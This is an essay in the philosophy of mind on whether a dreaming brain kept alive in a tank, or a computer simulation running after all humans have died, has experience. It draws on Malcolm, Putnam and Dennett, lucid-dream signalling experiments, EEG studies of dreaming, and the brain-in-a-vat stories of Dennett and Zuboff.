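# Whether a Dreaming Brain Outside a Body, or a Simulation with No Observers Left, Still Has Experience

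## The two cases and three meanings of "observer"

Philosophers of mind often study conscious experience by imagining a situation that lacks something experience usually comes with, such as a body or other people, and asking whether the experience would continue. In one such thought experiment, a dreaming brain stays active after surgeons remove it from its body. In a closely related one, a computer keeps running a simulation after the last human being has died. In both cases a physical process continues without its usual surroundings, and the question is whether any experience continues with it and, if so, where that experience would be.

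"Experience" has a technical sense here. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel held that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Seeing red and feeling afraid in a nightmare are both such states. Nagel's definition doesn't mention speech or behaviour, and he doubted that having experience implied anything about how an organism behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) uses the term in the same way for the sensations, thoughts and emotions in dreams.

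### A dreaming brain in a tank

A sleeping woman dreams that she is walking through a town. Without waking her, surgeons cut her optic nerves, her spinal cord and every other link between her brain and body, then move the brain to a tank, where a pump pushes a blood substitute through its arteries. By stipulation, the brain's activity continues just as it would have if she had stayed in bed. Does the dream continue too?

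Nobody has performed this operation on a person, but scientists discuss the possibility. Live Science's *Can minds persist when they are cut off from the world?* describes a 2020 study in which the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini count such an "ex cranio brain" among possible "islands of awareness", conscious systems that are not shaped by sensory input and cannot express themselves through movement.

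The life support would be hard to build. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) describes the requirements. The brain has to float in a fluid that carries off its waste. The blood substitute has to supply oxygen, glucose and many dissolved salts and proteins. The pump has to respond from moment to moment to the brain's activity, because blood flow in a living brain follows the activity of the neurons. Otherwise, the tissue's chemistry drifts out of the range in which it can survive.

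The familiar "brain in a vat" of philosophy is awake, and a supercomputer feeds it a false world through its nerves. Thompson and Cosmelli point out that a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and coordinate that stimulation with the brain's commands to move its missing eyes. With a dreaming brain, the experimenter could skip most of this work, because the brain produces its own scenes.

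Much dreaming happens in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. During this stage, scalp electrodes record fast, low-voltage activity resembling that of waking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The muscles lose nearly all their tone, so a person who runs in a dream lies still in bed. But REM sleep and dreaming can each occur without the other. According to *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*, damage to the brainstem can abolish REM sleep in people who still report dreams, and damage to the forebrain can end dreaming in people who still have REM sleep. The thought experiment requires only dreaming, in any sleep stage.

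The dreaming cortex is also active in an organised way. When researchers stimulate it with magnetic pulses, it responds with activity that *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* describes as both integrated and differentiated, meaning that regions affect one another and the overall pattern stays varied. Yet external stimuli cause very little of the dreaming cortex's ordinary activity. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states* calls the condition "disconnected consciousness" because experience stays vivid while external stimuli usually fail to affect it.

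Sleep only partly disconnects a dreamer from the body and the outside world. The sound of an alarm clock can become a siren in a dream. When experimenters inflated a blood-pressure cuff on sleepers' legs, the resulting dreams included one about wearing strange shoes and one about an accident to somebody else's leg. So the surgeons do take something from the woman, because in bed she still had a little sensation and some slight capacity to move. How much the tank differs from the bed is therefore partly an empirical question. Theodor Rüber of University Hospital Bonn, speaking to Scientific American about brain hemispheres that surgery has isolated inside the skull, guessed that any experience left there might feel like dreaming.

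### A computer with nobody left outside

In the other case, a computer sits in a sealed building, with solar panels for power and machines that replace its worn-out parts. Programmers start a simulation on it. Years later the last human dies, and the computer keeps running. Its circuits go through the same steps they would have if people were still alive to look at the screens. If anyone inside the simulation was having experiences before that death, do they still have them afterward?

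Describing this as a simulation with "no observers left" is ambiguous, because "observer" can mean a subject, a viewer or an interpreter. The case looks quite different depending on which of them has gone.

A subject is whoever has the experience, which in the tank is the dreamer. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, use "observer" in this sense, for any conscious agent, and say in a footnote that "thinker" might be a better word. On Nagel's account, experience requires a subject. He argued that a Martian without eyesight could understand lightning as a physical event, but that nothing would remain of what it is like to be a bat if one removed the bat's point of view.

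A viewer is someone outside the system who watches it or receives its reports. A researcher who wakes a sleeper and writes down her dream is a viewer, and so is an engineer watching a simulation on a screen. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, take it as obvious that people experience things in dreams whether or not anybody wakes them to ask, though some philosophers have denied it. Nagel gave a mathematical example of a fact that needs no human witness when he wrote that transfinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them.

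An interpreter assigns meaning to a system's physical states. Suppose an electronic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. If an engineer reads 5 volts as "true" and 0 as "false", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If she swaps the labels, the same hardware computes OR, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes this example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues and concludes that computational structure is always a matter of what physical states mean to some observer, so it cannot ground consciousness.

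Philosophers call a property observer-relative when a thing has it only because people treat the thing in a certain way. Banknotes, for example, are money only because people treat them as money, and if everyone died they would be just paper. The philosopher John Searle argued that computation is also observer-relative. If he is right, a computer left on after the last human death would still carry current but would not be running a program. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) agree that labels imposed from outside cannot ground experience, but they argue that a physical system can also have computational structure intrinsically, and that structure would remain with no people left.

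The "observer" who appears in discussions of measurement in quantum physics is a different matter.

If "no observers left" means that no viewers are left, it is true by stipulation and gives no information about what goes on inside the machine. If it means that no subjects are left, it assumes that nobody in the simulation is conscious, which is the question in dispute. A simulated person who felt afraid would be a subject, so the world would still contain an observer. It would be neutral to say only that no human being is alive outside the computer.

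The simulated person also can't easily be the missing interpreter. If a program exists only under an interpretation, as some people think, then the simulated person exists only if something else has already supplied that interpretation.

### What the computer might hold

Whether the machine contains anything that could be a subject of experience depends on what it simulates. If it simulates a storm, the numbers in its memory stand for pressure, temperature and wind speed because meteorologists read them that way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) calls this relation external simulation. No one supposes that the simulated storm feels anything, and when the meteorologists die, the only change is that no one is left to interpret the numbers.

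It might instead be a person. Schneider and Olum describe the simplest design, in which memory stores the complete state of a brain, down to its neurons or even its atoms. A program repeatedly computes the next state from the current one and simulated sensory input, in steps much shorter than any process in the brain. They assume that a faithful enough simulation of the body's biochemistry would also produce consciousness. Critics answer that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma reply that this comparison is less decisive than it seems, because simulated water may still make a simulated body float. They say critics have to name the feature of the brain that experience depends on and the program lacks.

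A recording of an earlier run is a third possibility, and a tiny example from Kanai and Ma brings out how it differs from the run itself. A machine holds two binary digits, x and y, and receives a further digit, u, at every step. Its rule is:

new x = old y

new y = old x ⊕ u

The sign ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two digits is 1. If x and y start at 0 and the inputs are 1, then 0, then 1, the machine displays x as 0, 0, 1, 0. A player that has stored those four digits displays the same thing. If the first input is 0 instead, the machine displays 0, 0, 0, 0, but the player still displays 0, 0, 1, 0 because nothing in it depends on the input.

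This is why Kanai and Ma's definition of implementation requires more than one matching history. A system implements a computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and change as the computation requires for every input and disturbance it covers. The player matches only one run, so it does not implement the computation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin found an awkward consequence of this definition, which *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) retells. A machine called Klara carries out a conscious computation. A machine called Olympia goes through the same sequence of states by reading them from a recording. Olympia would respond wrongly to other inputs, but an engineer can attach a spare Klara that takes over if anything departs from the recording. Nothing ever does, so the spare stays idle. Anyone who says the recording has no experience because it would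 respond wrongly to other inputs now has to explain how attaching an idle machine could give it experience. Brains raise the same problem. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording the firing of every neuron during an experience and playing it back into the same neurons.

Finally, the computer might store data without running it. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) describes a biological parallel, a perfect copy of a brain's structure with no activity in it, and treats the copy as having no experience. Most people would say the same of data stored on a disk.

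Schneider and Olum doubt that anyone can defend that distinction. They start with a second computer that copies each state from the first instead of computing it. One might exclude the copier because its states do not produce one another. But they then suppose that it copies a state, computes the identical state, and writes it over the copy, and they ask whether storing data that was already there makes it a thinker. Next they let the copier take its states from a magnetic tape, and then break its memory so that it retains nothing it writes. Since the copier never reads that memory, the breakage seems irrelevant, and the tape alone appears to be enough. They find this conclusion deeply troubling and see no clear criterion that blocks it. Kanai and Ma's definition does exclude the tape, because the tape responds to nothing, but anyone who uses it must also accept what it implies about the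 idle Klara.

### Causing an experience and constituting it

A violinist causes a note, but the note consists of vibrating air. The blood supply to the brain in the tank is likewise a cause of its dream, since the dream ends if the pump fails, but it does not follow that blood is part of what the dream consists of. Tononi and Koch class the supply of oxygenated blood, along with the activity of certain arousing centres in the brainstem, as enabling factors, which must be in place for any experience to occur. They distinguish these from the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal neural mechanisms that together suffice for a particular experience against a constant background. The word "correlates" is deliberately cautious because, as *The No-Report Paradigm* notes, it leaves open whether those mechanisms produce experience or constitute it.

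If blood is only an enabling factor, a pump can replace the heart and the dream need not change. Brainstem arousal is harder to classify. Thompson and Cosmelli object that researchers usually compare one experience with another in people who are already conscious, and so take for granted the background state that the brainstem helps to sustain. They suggest that what makes a creature conscious at all may include the constant exchange between the brainstem and the body it regulates.

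Internalism about experience is the view that its physical basis lies wholly in the brain. The philosopher Ned Block, whose position Thompson and Cosmelli describe and criticize, accepts that the body and its movements cause perceptual experience but holds that brain activity alone constitutes it. On this view, the experience would occur whenever the right brain state did, even if that state arose from a chance fluctuation of particles. Externalism is the view that the basis includes parts of the body and its surroundings. Externalists can still account for dreams. *Attuning to the World* argues that the sleeping brain recycles processes from waking perception, so dreams depend indirectly on past contact with the world, which the woman whose brain is in the tank has had.

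The corresponding position for the computer is computational functionalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the hardware. On this view, the solar panels support the computation as the pump supports the brain. An internalist need not accept computational functionalism. Someone may think that experience lies wholly in the brain because of the brain's chemistry, and so not expect a program to have any. A functionalist may also think that the right computation has to include a simulated body and a simulated town for it to walk through.

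The brain in the tank will never wake up and tell anyone what it dreamed, so its case depends first on whether an unreported dream is an experience. If it is, the next question is whether the body the surgeons left behind only caused the woman's experience or partly constituted it. For the unattended computer, the question is whether it still computes when nobody is left to interpret its voltages.

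## Whether a dream nobody reports is an experience, from 1959 to the sleep laboratory

Philosophers and psychologists have mostly believed that a dream is an experience people have during sleep and sometimes describe afterwards. Descartes held that any thought a person has while awake can also come to him in sleep, and Bertrand Russell held that dreamers really see and hear things. If they were right, a dream doesn't depend on being described, so a brain in a tank could dream without describing anything. In *Dreaming*, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm (1959) called the view that dreams are experiences during sleep "the received opinion" and argued that it made no sense.

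### Malcolm's argument from the waking report

Malcolm began with the sentence "I am asleep." He held that a sleeping man can mumble these words but cannot assert them. A court trying to find out whether a man was asleep at midnight would not accept his saying "I am asleep" at midnight as evidence. If he was aware of saying it, he was awake and the sentence was false, and if he was unaware of saying it, he was not claiming anything.

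Malcolm argued that nobody could find out whether a person knows how to use the sentence "I am asleep" to judge silently, while sleeping, that he is asleep. We can check that someone understands "The wind is blowing hard" by noticing that he says it when the wind is blowing hard. To check "I am asleep" the same way, we would have to know that the man was asleep and also aware of saying it, but whatever showed that he was aware would show that he was awake. His testimony the next morning doesn't help, because it counts as evidence only if he already knew how to apply the sentence to himself while asleep. Malcolm concluded that the idea of a judgment made in sleep is senseless, and he extended this conclusion to every other mental act or occurrence in sleep except dreams.

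Malcolm based his account of dreams on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word cannot get its meaning from a private inner state. If each of us learned the word "dreaming" by noticing some process in ourselves, nobody could establish that two people meant the same process, or even that one person meant the same process each time. Malcolm held that the concept must come from something public, which is that people tell dreams when they wake. Telling a dream on waking is therefore his criterion for having had one. A criterion settles whether someone dreamed because of what the word means, whereas a symptom only makes it likely.

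Malcolm did not deny that people dream. In his view, a man who sleeps soundly for an hour and then tells a dream has dreamt, but he is not describing thoughts and feelings he had during that hour. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Malcolm compared having feelings in a dream with climbing a mountain in a dream. Nobody infers from the dreamt climb that the man climbed a mountain in his sleep, and Malcolm thought it equally wrong to infer from dreamt fear that he was afraid in his sleep. He also held that a dream has no length and no time of night. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* traces to this view the claim that it is senseless to ask when, during his sleep, a man dreamt.

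The woman whose brain is in the tank will never wake to tell a dream, and if Malcolm was right, nothing else could make it true that she had one. The sentence "her dream continues in the tank" would then describe nothing, rather than something scientists could not check, and no dream would have been going on in her bed for the surgeons to preserve. Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, lists Malcolm's criteria for sound sleep as lying down, being unaware of one's surroundings and not responding to stimuli. A brain cannot lie down, so even the word "asleep" would hardly apply to her.

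The same reasoning applies to people who die in their sleep. If a man dies at four in the morning, then under Malcolm's criterion there is no answer to whether he was having a nightmare five minutes earlier. Most people would say that he either was or wasn't, and that his death only prevents anyone from finding out.

### Putnam's reply about criteria

Malcolm was writing just as laboratories began to study dreams. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported the discovery of rapid eye movements in sleep. According to Psychiatric News' *’53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*, they woke people 27 times during these movements and heard 20 reports of dreams. Of 23 awakenings while the eyes were still, 19 produced no recall. By 1957 William Dement and Kleitman had proposed using REM sleep as an objective sign of when people dream and for how long. Malcolm objected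 that a physiologist who adopts such a test has changed the meaning of "dreaming" and is studying something else.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam answered Malcolm in 1962 with a medical example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Doctors recognise multiple sclerosis by its symptoms, which vary and resemble those of other diseases. Suppose neurologists come to believe that a certain virus causes it. On Malcolm's account, they now have a new concept and are no longer talking about multiple sclerosis. Putnam thought it obvious that they are talking about the same disease and know more about it. In the same way, someone who discovers a bodily sign of dreaming has learned something about dreaming.

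Putnam also denied Malcolm's claim that the meaning of "dream" includes a link to waking. He wrote that anyone compiling a dictionary would notice that a pediatrician has to be a doctor, but would find no such connection between dreams and waking impressions. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor attacked the demand for a criterion in 1965. They argued that people are justified in believing something when it belongs to a simple and plausible explanation that predicts well, even if no single test settles it. Thomas Nagel had already replied to Malcolm in 1959. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that even if ordinary English forbids the word "experience" for what happens in sleep, that is a fact about the word and doesn't imply that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream.

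Malcolm's claim that sleep excludes consciousness also conflates two senses of "conscious" that the philosopher David Rosenthal later distinguished. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responds to its surroundings, while a mental state is conscious when its owner is having an experience. A sleeper who responds to nothing around her is unconscious in the first sense but may still be having an experience.

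Putnam's reply matters for the tank because it treats the waking report as evidence of dreaming rather than its definition, so other evidence can take its place. A doctor who trusts the test for the virus could diagnose a patient who has no symptoms yet. Similarly, a physiologist with an equally trustworthy sign of dreaming could apply it to a sleeper who will never wake. But Putnam doesn't identify such a sign, and the only way to check a candidate is to try it first on people who wake up and can say whether they dreamed.

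### Dennett's cassettes

Daniel Dennett agreed with Putnam that evidence could settle the question, but he argued in "Are Dreams Experiences?" (1976) that the evidence of the time had not, because another theory explained dream reports just as well. In that theory, the brain puts together a false memory and inserts it at the moment of waking, like a prerecorded cassette. The person seems to remember walking through a town, but she is experiencing the walk for the first time. If this is right, Dennett wrote, "it is not like anything to dream", although it is like something to have dreamt.

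Dennett supported the theory with dreams that seem to lead up to a real sound or touch. In one of his own, he searched at length for a neighbour's goat, and when he found it, its bleating turned out to be his alarm clock. In an experiment he cited, researchers dripped water on the back of a man in REM sleep. The man reported dreaming that he was singing in an opera when water struck the soprano, and that it dripped on his own back as he bent over her. If people experience such stories in order while they sleep, the early scenes lead up to a stimulus that hasn't happened yet. Dennett thought it more likely that the brain chooses or composes the whole story after the stimulus arrives.

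These cases have other explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often wake at their usual hour even without an alarm, and Dennett had set the clock himself, so his sleeping brain may have been expecting the alarm. Rosen thinks people do have experiences in sleep but often rework them into tidier stories when they wake, because the memories are poor and the events were strange.

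In another version of Dennett's theory, the brain unconsciously composes the dream during sleep, scene by scene, at the pace the sleeper will later seem to remember. Her eyes may follow a dreamed tennis match, and her legs may twitch as she dreams of running away, but she experiences nothing until she wakes. This version is much harder to test, because it predicts nearly every bodily sign that the received view predicts.

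The two theories predict the same dream reports from an ordinary sleeper, but they disagree about the woman in the tank. The received view implies that she is experiencing a walk through a town, whereas Dennett's theory implies that her brain is preparing a memory she will never recall and that she never experiences anything.

### Signals from inside a dream

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that she is dreaming. Dennett argued that reports of such dreams could be false memories that include the thought "this is a dream." Testing this required a signal from the dreamer during the dream. The paralysis of REM sleep spares the muscles that move the eyes, as the 2024 review *The new science of sleep* explains. Keith Hearne in 1978, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues in 1981, therefore asked lucid dreamers to make an agreed series of eye movements, such as left-right-left-right, as soon as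 they knew they were dreaming. The movements were clear on the recordings while the other measurements showed REM sleep.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recording that contains five signals. The participant signalled that he was lucid, flew around, and signalled that he had woken up. Then he realised that he had only dreamt of waking, and signalled that he was lucid again. He made too many movements, so he corrected the signal, and finally he signalled that he really was awake. The account he gave before seeing the recording matched it. In another experiment, dreamers signalled, counted to ten in the dream and signalled again, and LaBerge concluded that dreamt time passes at about the same rate as waking time. A story inserted all at once on waking could not have produced two signals seconds apart.

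A follower of Dennett could still say that the participants had memorised the instructions before going to bed and that their brains carried them out unconsciously. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) made this harder to defend by asking dreamers questions they had not heard before. Four laboratories, in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands, tested 36 people. After one of them, a 19-year-old, signalled that he was lucid, an experimenter asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he moved his eyes left-right twice to answer 2. A man with narcolepsy answered yes-or-no questions by tensing different facial muscles for yes and no.

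In 158 attempts during lucid dreams that the sleeper had signalled, the teams recorded only 29 correct answers, all from six people, and 5 wrong ones. The judges could not agree on what the response was in about 18 percent of attempts, and the sleeper did not respond in 60 percent. The teams also tried 379 times when the sleeper neither signalled lucidity nor reported it later, and got one correct answer. This difference makes it unlikely that the correct answers during signalled lucid dreams were accidental eye movements.

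Malcolm would have said that anyone who can answer a subtraction problem isn't sound asleep. Three independent experts who examined the recordings agreed unanimously on REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. Their verdict counts against Malcolm only if Putnam is right that brain recordings can reveal the same sleep that people talked about before such recordings existed. Konkoly and colleagues do not rule out that part of a brain may be awake while the rest is in REM sleep.

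The signals also did not always match the waking reports. A German participant received the problem "4 minus 0" in flashes of Morse code and correctly answered 4, but on waking he said that the problem had been "4 plus 0". Other participants forgot the entire conversation. Malcolm's criterion would make the waking report the final authority, but recordings made during these dreams show that the reports were wrong or incomplete.

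Lucid dreams are unusual, and someone could accept that lucid dreamers are conscious, because they have in effect woken up inside a dream, but hold that ordinary dreams are unconscious. Against this view, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a dream that LaBerge and Howard Rheingold published, in which a man finds himself crawling along a San Francisco sidewalk. He wonders why he can't walk, becomes afraid of a stranger, reflects that he has always walked upright in this city, and only then realises that he is dreaming. He was puzzled and afraid before he was lucid, so it would be odd if he became conscious only at the last step. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary between lucid and ordinary dreams, but it relies on his memory of the part before lucidity, the kind of memory Dennett questioned.

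### Waking people and comparing brain recordings

Ordinary dreams need a different method. Researchers record a sleeper's brain activity, wake her at a moment she can't predict, ask what was going through her mind, and repeat this through the night. They compare the seconds before she woke and reported a dream with the seconds before she woke and reported nothing. Because both recordings come from sleep, the comparison avoids many of the differences between a sleeping brain and a waking one.

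For *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Siclari, Baird and colleagues recorded sleepers' brain activity with 256 electrodes on each scalp. They woke 32 people 233 times, and another seven, whom they had trained to describe their dreams, 815 times. Participants could report an experience, an experience whose content they couldn't recall, or no experience. In both REM and non-REM sleep, slow activity of one to four cycles per second was weaker before reports of experience than before reports of no experience. This difference appeared in a region at the back of the cortex that the researchers call the posterior hot zone. Such slow activity reflects neurons that repeatedly stop firing together, which disrupts communication between areas of the cortex.

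They also found brain activity that matched what people dreamt about. When a dream contained a face, fast activity was stronger in an area that responds to faces in waking life, and dreams with speech went with activity in an area that handles language. The team takes this as evidence that dream reports describe experiences during sleep and are not invented on waking. The finding does count against invention on waking, since the matching activity came first. But we would also expect that activity if the sleeping brain were composing the story unconsciously, as in Dennett's other version.

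In a final experiment, a computer monitored the hot zone of seven new sleepers during non-REM sleep and woke them when the activity passed a threshold. After the researchers discarded recordings with artefacts, 33 of 36 predictions of a dream were correct, as were 21 of 26 predictions of no experience, or 87 percent overall. That figure applies only to moments when the pattern was pronounced enough to trigger an awakening, not to every minute of the night.

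The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold thought the team's conclusions went too far. He told The Scientist, in *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, that the data showed that the hot zone is involved in dreaming, but he said that treating it as the whole basis of dreaming was like explaining a signature by the thumb and index finger while forgetting the brain.

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, made a more basic objection. A person who wakes and reports nothing may have had no dream or may have forgotten it. The recordings labelled "no experience" therefore mix dreamless sleep with forgotten dreams in unknown proportions, and the comparison can at best show what precedes recalling a dream. Kant had already noticed this difficulty when he suggested, in a remark that Malcolm quotes, that the mind might reason best in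 the deepest sleep, since our failure to remember it does not prove it didn't happen. Ruby adds that part of the hot zone plays a role in memory for past events, and that people with damage there often stop reporting dreams.

Siclari and colleagues partly answered this. People who said they had been dreaming but couldn't recall the content showed the same drop in slow activity as people who could. So the drop does not depend on remembering what the dream was about. Still, a person who says "I was dreaming, but it's gone" remembers that she was dreaming. If she had forgotten that too, the researchers would have grouped her with people who reported no dream.

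### How well the findings have held up

*The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020) tested the method blind. One team collected 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, half preceding a report of a dream and half preceding a report of dreamless sleep. Another team, without seeing the reports, tried to sort the recordings into dreaming and dreamless sleep using the strength of brain waves at different frequencies. The first team revealed more about which recordings belonged together over five rounds, but the sorting was never significantly better than chance.

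With only 54 recordings, a weak relationship could easily escape notice, which is one reason researchers have since pooled their data. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, combine 20 datasets with 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings. In an analysis of six of these datasets, they trained computer programs to tell recordings before a dream report from recordings before a report of no experience, using three electrodes. They scored the programs by how often a randomly chosen dream recording would rank above a randomly chosen dreamless one, so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best scores were 0.59 for non-REM sleep and 0.70 for REM sleep. (Simple accuracy would have been misleading in REM sleep, where 282 of the 333 recordings preceded a dream, so a program that always answered "dream" would have been right 85 percent of the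 time.)

These scores are better than chance but far too low for anyone to use such a program today to decide whether a particular silent brain is dreaming. More electrodes over the back of the head might raise them. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a 2025 review of awakening studies, notes that researchers still have no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming. Wong and colleagues write that scientists have not yet determined whether awareness is present when no report is available.

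People under anaesthesia may also have experiences while cut off from their surroundings. A 2026 review, *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, found only seven studies of brain activity at such times. In one of them, Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke people under the sedative dexmedetomidine, then checked the brain patterns they had found against people under another drug, propofol, and people in natural sleep. Such comparisons matter because a sign of dreaming that works only in healthy sleepers would be of little use for a brain in a tank. Under both drugs, slow activity was stronger in people whose experience was cut off from their surroundings than in people who were still aware of them. But both groups were having experiences, so researchers can't use this difference to determine whether a disconnected person is conscious.

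### From reported dreams to unreportable ones

Every result so far depends on someone who spoke or signalled, and the woman in the tank can do neither. If she became lucid and tried to move her eyes left and right, the command would stop where the surgeons cut the nerves. Applying these results to her requires a step-by-step argument.

Suppose a woman's brain does exactly the same thing on three nights until three in the morning. On Monday a researcher in a sleep laboratory wakes her at three, and she describes a walk through a town. On Tuesday nobody wakes her, and by breakfast she remembers nothing. On Wednesday her brain is in a tank, outside her body. If she was experiencing the walk just before three on Monday, she was experiencing it on Tuesday too, because waking her at three cannot change what she felt a minute earlier. And if the brain's activity is all that experience requires,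 she was also experiencing it on Wednesday.

The step from Monday to Tuesday is the strongest. People forget many waking experiences within minutes, and nobody concludes that they never had them. Similarly, the lucid dreamers didn't answer most of the questions put to them after they had signalled, but it would be strange to suppose that they lost consciousness each time they failed to reply.

Someone who wants to resist the argument can start with the Monday case. Dennett's unconscious composer would produce the same brain activity and the same report at three, with no experience beforehand. This is unlikely for the lucid dreamers who did arithmetic, unless unconscious processes can understand a new question, work out the answer and choose the agreed way of giving it. Rosen warns that such processes can do more than people once assumed, and cites patients diagnosed as unconscious whose brains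 responded differently to sensible and senseless sentence endings. But anyone who thinks unconscious processes can answer questions this way will find it hard to say why a waking person's answers are evidence of experience. The case for experience in ordinary dreams rests on their resemblance to lucid dreams and to waking perception, which is good evidence but not proof.

Ruby's objection concerns the detection of dreams. If the posterior hot zone reflects the storing of memories, then finding the same pattern in the tank would show only that the woman would have reported a dream if she could have woken. The thought experiment avoids this difficulty because it stipulates that her brain activity is the same as in bed. Nobody could stipulate that for a real isolated brain, because surgery and an artificial blood supply might change the activity or what a given pattern indicates. Siclari and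 colleagues point out that people sometimes have experiences even with slow waves across much of the cortex, so a scientist who saw slow waves in the tank could not conclude from them alone that no one was dreaming.

Sleep laboratories have never tested the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. Every sleeper in the pooled database had a body, with a heartbeat, breathing and nerves running to and from the brain. The recordings show which differences in brain activity go with a reported dream under those conditions, but not whether the same activity would be enough for experience without a body.

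## Stories about brains removed from their bodies, 1978 to 1981

No laboratory can remove a sleeper's brain to see whether the dream continues, so philosophers have explored the question through stories. In his 1973 book *Thought*, Gilbert Harman asked readers to imagine that they had lost their bodies in an accident and a laboratory was keeping their brains alive and playing them a tape of twentieth-century life. In 1976, the year he published his doubts about dreams, Dennett made up a longer story and credited Harman's passage. Arnold Zuboff published another in 1981. The stories can't show that an isolated brain has experiences, because their authors decide what happens. But each author removes some of the conditions in which brains normally work, and readers can notice where they stop believing the experience would continue.

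### Dennett's brain in Houston

Dennett (1978) tells *Where Am I?* as if it had happened to him. The Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its radiation harms brain tissue and nothing else, so surgeons move his brain to a vat in Houston, Texas, before he goes. Wherever they cut a nerve, they attach one tiny radio to the brain and another to the stump left in his skull. They tell him this only stretches his nerves. They argue that moving his brain an inch inside his skull wouldn't affect his mind, so moving it farther shouldn't either.

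After the operation he walks to the laboratory and looks at his brain through the glass. He believes that his thoughts are happening in that brain, so he tries to think of himself as floating in the vat while his own eyes stare at him. He can't do it. Whenever he thinks "here", he means the place where his body is.

He considers three answers to the question in the title. The first is that he is wherever his body is, but if Tom and Dick exchanged brains, the man with Dick's body would remember Tom's life and say he was Tom. The second is that he is wherever his brain is, but if he robbed a bank and the state locked up only his brain, he would consider himself a free man. The third is that he is wherever his point of view is. Workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical hands feel as if they were inside the sealed chamber, but it seems an exaggeration to say that they travel there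 and back. Later he decides that he is in two places at once, like someone with a foot in each of two states, and finds the question less important than before.

These answers are about where a person is. The brain in the vat produces his experience, but he seems to himself to be outside the vat, looking in. In ordinary life we seem to be roughly where our brains are, so we have no reason to distinguish the two locations.

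The surgeons did more than stretch Dennett's nerves, because a body also affects its brain through the blood, and the radios don't replace that connection. Dennett jokes that he can now drink any amount without getting drunk, because the alcohol reaches his liver but not his brain, and that when aspirin doesn't help his sprained wrist, he has Houston give his brain codeine. Someone who thinks this chemical exchange is part of experience itself could already object at this stage of the story.

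The radio links fail while he is under Tulsa. He loses his hearing, his speech, the use of his right hand and then his sight. When the last link goes, he takes several minutes to realise that he is now a disembodied brain in Houston. He announces that he has proved the soul immaterial, on the grounds that he has travelled from Tulsa to Houston at the speed of light without gaining any mass. Nothing had travelled, because the brain producing his experience had been in Houston all along and he had only changed his mind about where he was.

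He panics, but without a pounding heart or the tingle of adrenaline in his arms. He feels a sinking in his bowels and hopes that his body is coming back, then decides that it is a phantom sensation like those amputees have. This part of the story comes closest to the woman in the tank. Dennett assumes that experience continues without a body, which is the point in dispute. For someone who shares that assumption, his story suggests that if the woman's heart seems to pound in a nightmare, her brain must be producing the feeling by itself.

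The technicians sedate him and later give him a new body. When he visits his brain again, he switches off its transmitter. Doing this had made him collapse the first time, but now nothing happens. The technicians explain that they had built a computer program, Hubert, that copies his brain's processing and runs at the same speed. They had fed it the same signals as the brain, and for weeks the two had produced identical outputs. Hubert now controls his body. He finds that he can switch between his brain and Hubert mid-sentence without noticing any difference.

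This doesn't show that Hubert has experiences. Since the outputs match, the man would say "I notice no difference" whether or not the program felt anything. A functionalist can say that Hubert has the same experiences as the brain because it does the same processing. A critic can say that when Hubert is in control, the brain in the vat still receives the body's signals and has all the experiences, while an unconscious program moves the mouth.

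In the last scene he flips the switch during a lecture, and someone else starts speaking through his mouth, greatly relieved. Two weeks earlier the brain and the program had begun to differ slightly, and the difference had grown. One of them kept control of the body, though neither knows whether that one was the brain or the program. The other felt whatever happened to the body but couldn't move it or speak, and says it was "like being carried around in a cage".

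If the speaker is telling the truth, it had been suffering for two weeks without any viewer knowing. Its misery began before it could complain, and would have been just as bad if nobody had touched the switch. The same reasoning connected a dreamer whom a researcher wakes with one whom nobody wakes. But if the speaker is Hubert, its complaint can't settle whether it suffered, because a program that copied Dennett's brain well enough would complain either way.

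### Zuboff's brain in pieces

*The Story of a Brain* (Zuboff, 1981) begins with a rich young man whose whole body is rotting except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and use a machine to make its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences, such as looking through a hole in the ice of a pond. The friends disagree about whether an experience consists of neural firing or is an effect of it, but they all agree that the firing determines whether he has an experience and what it is like. On this theory, a body and a pond matter only because they normally make the neurons fire in the right pattern.

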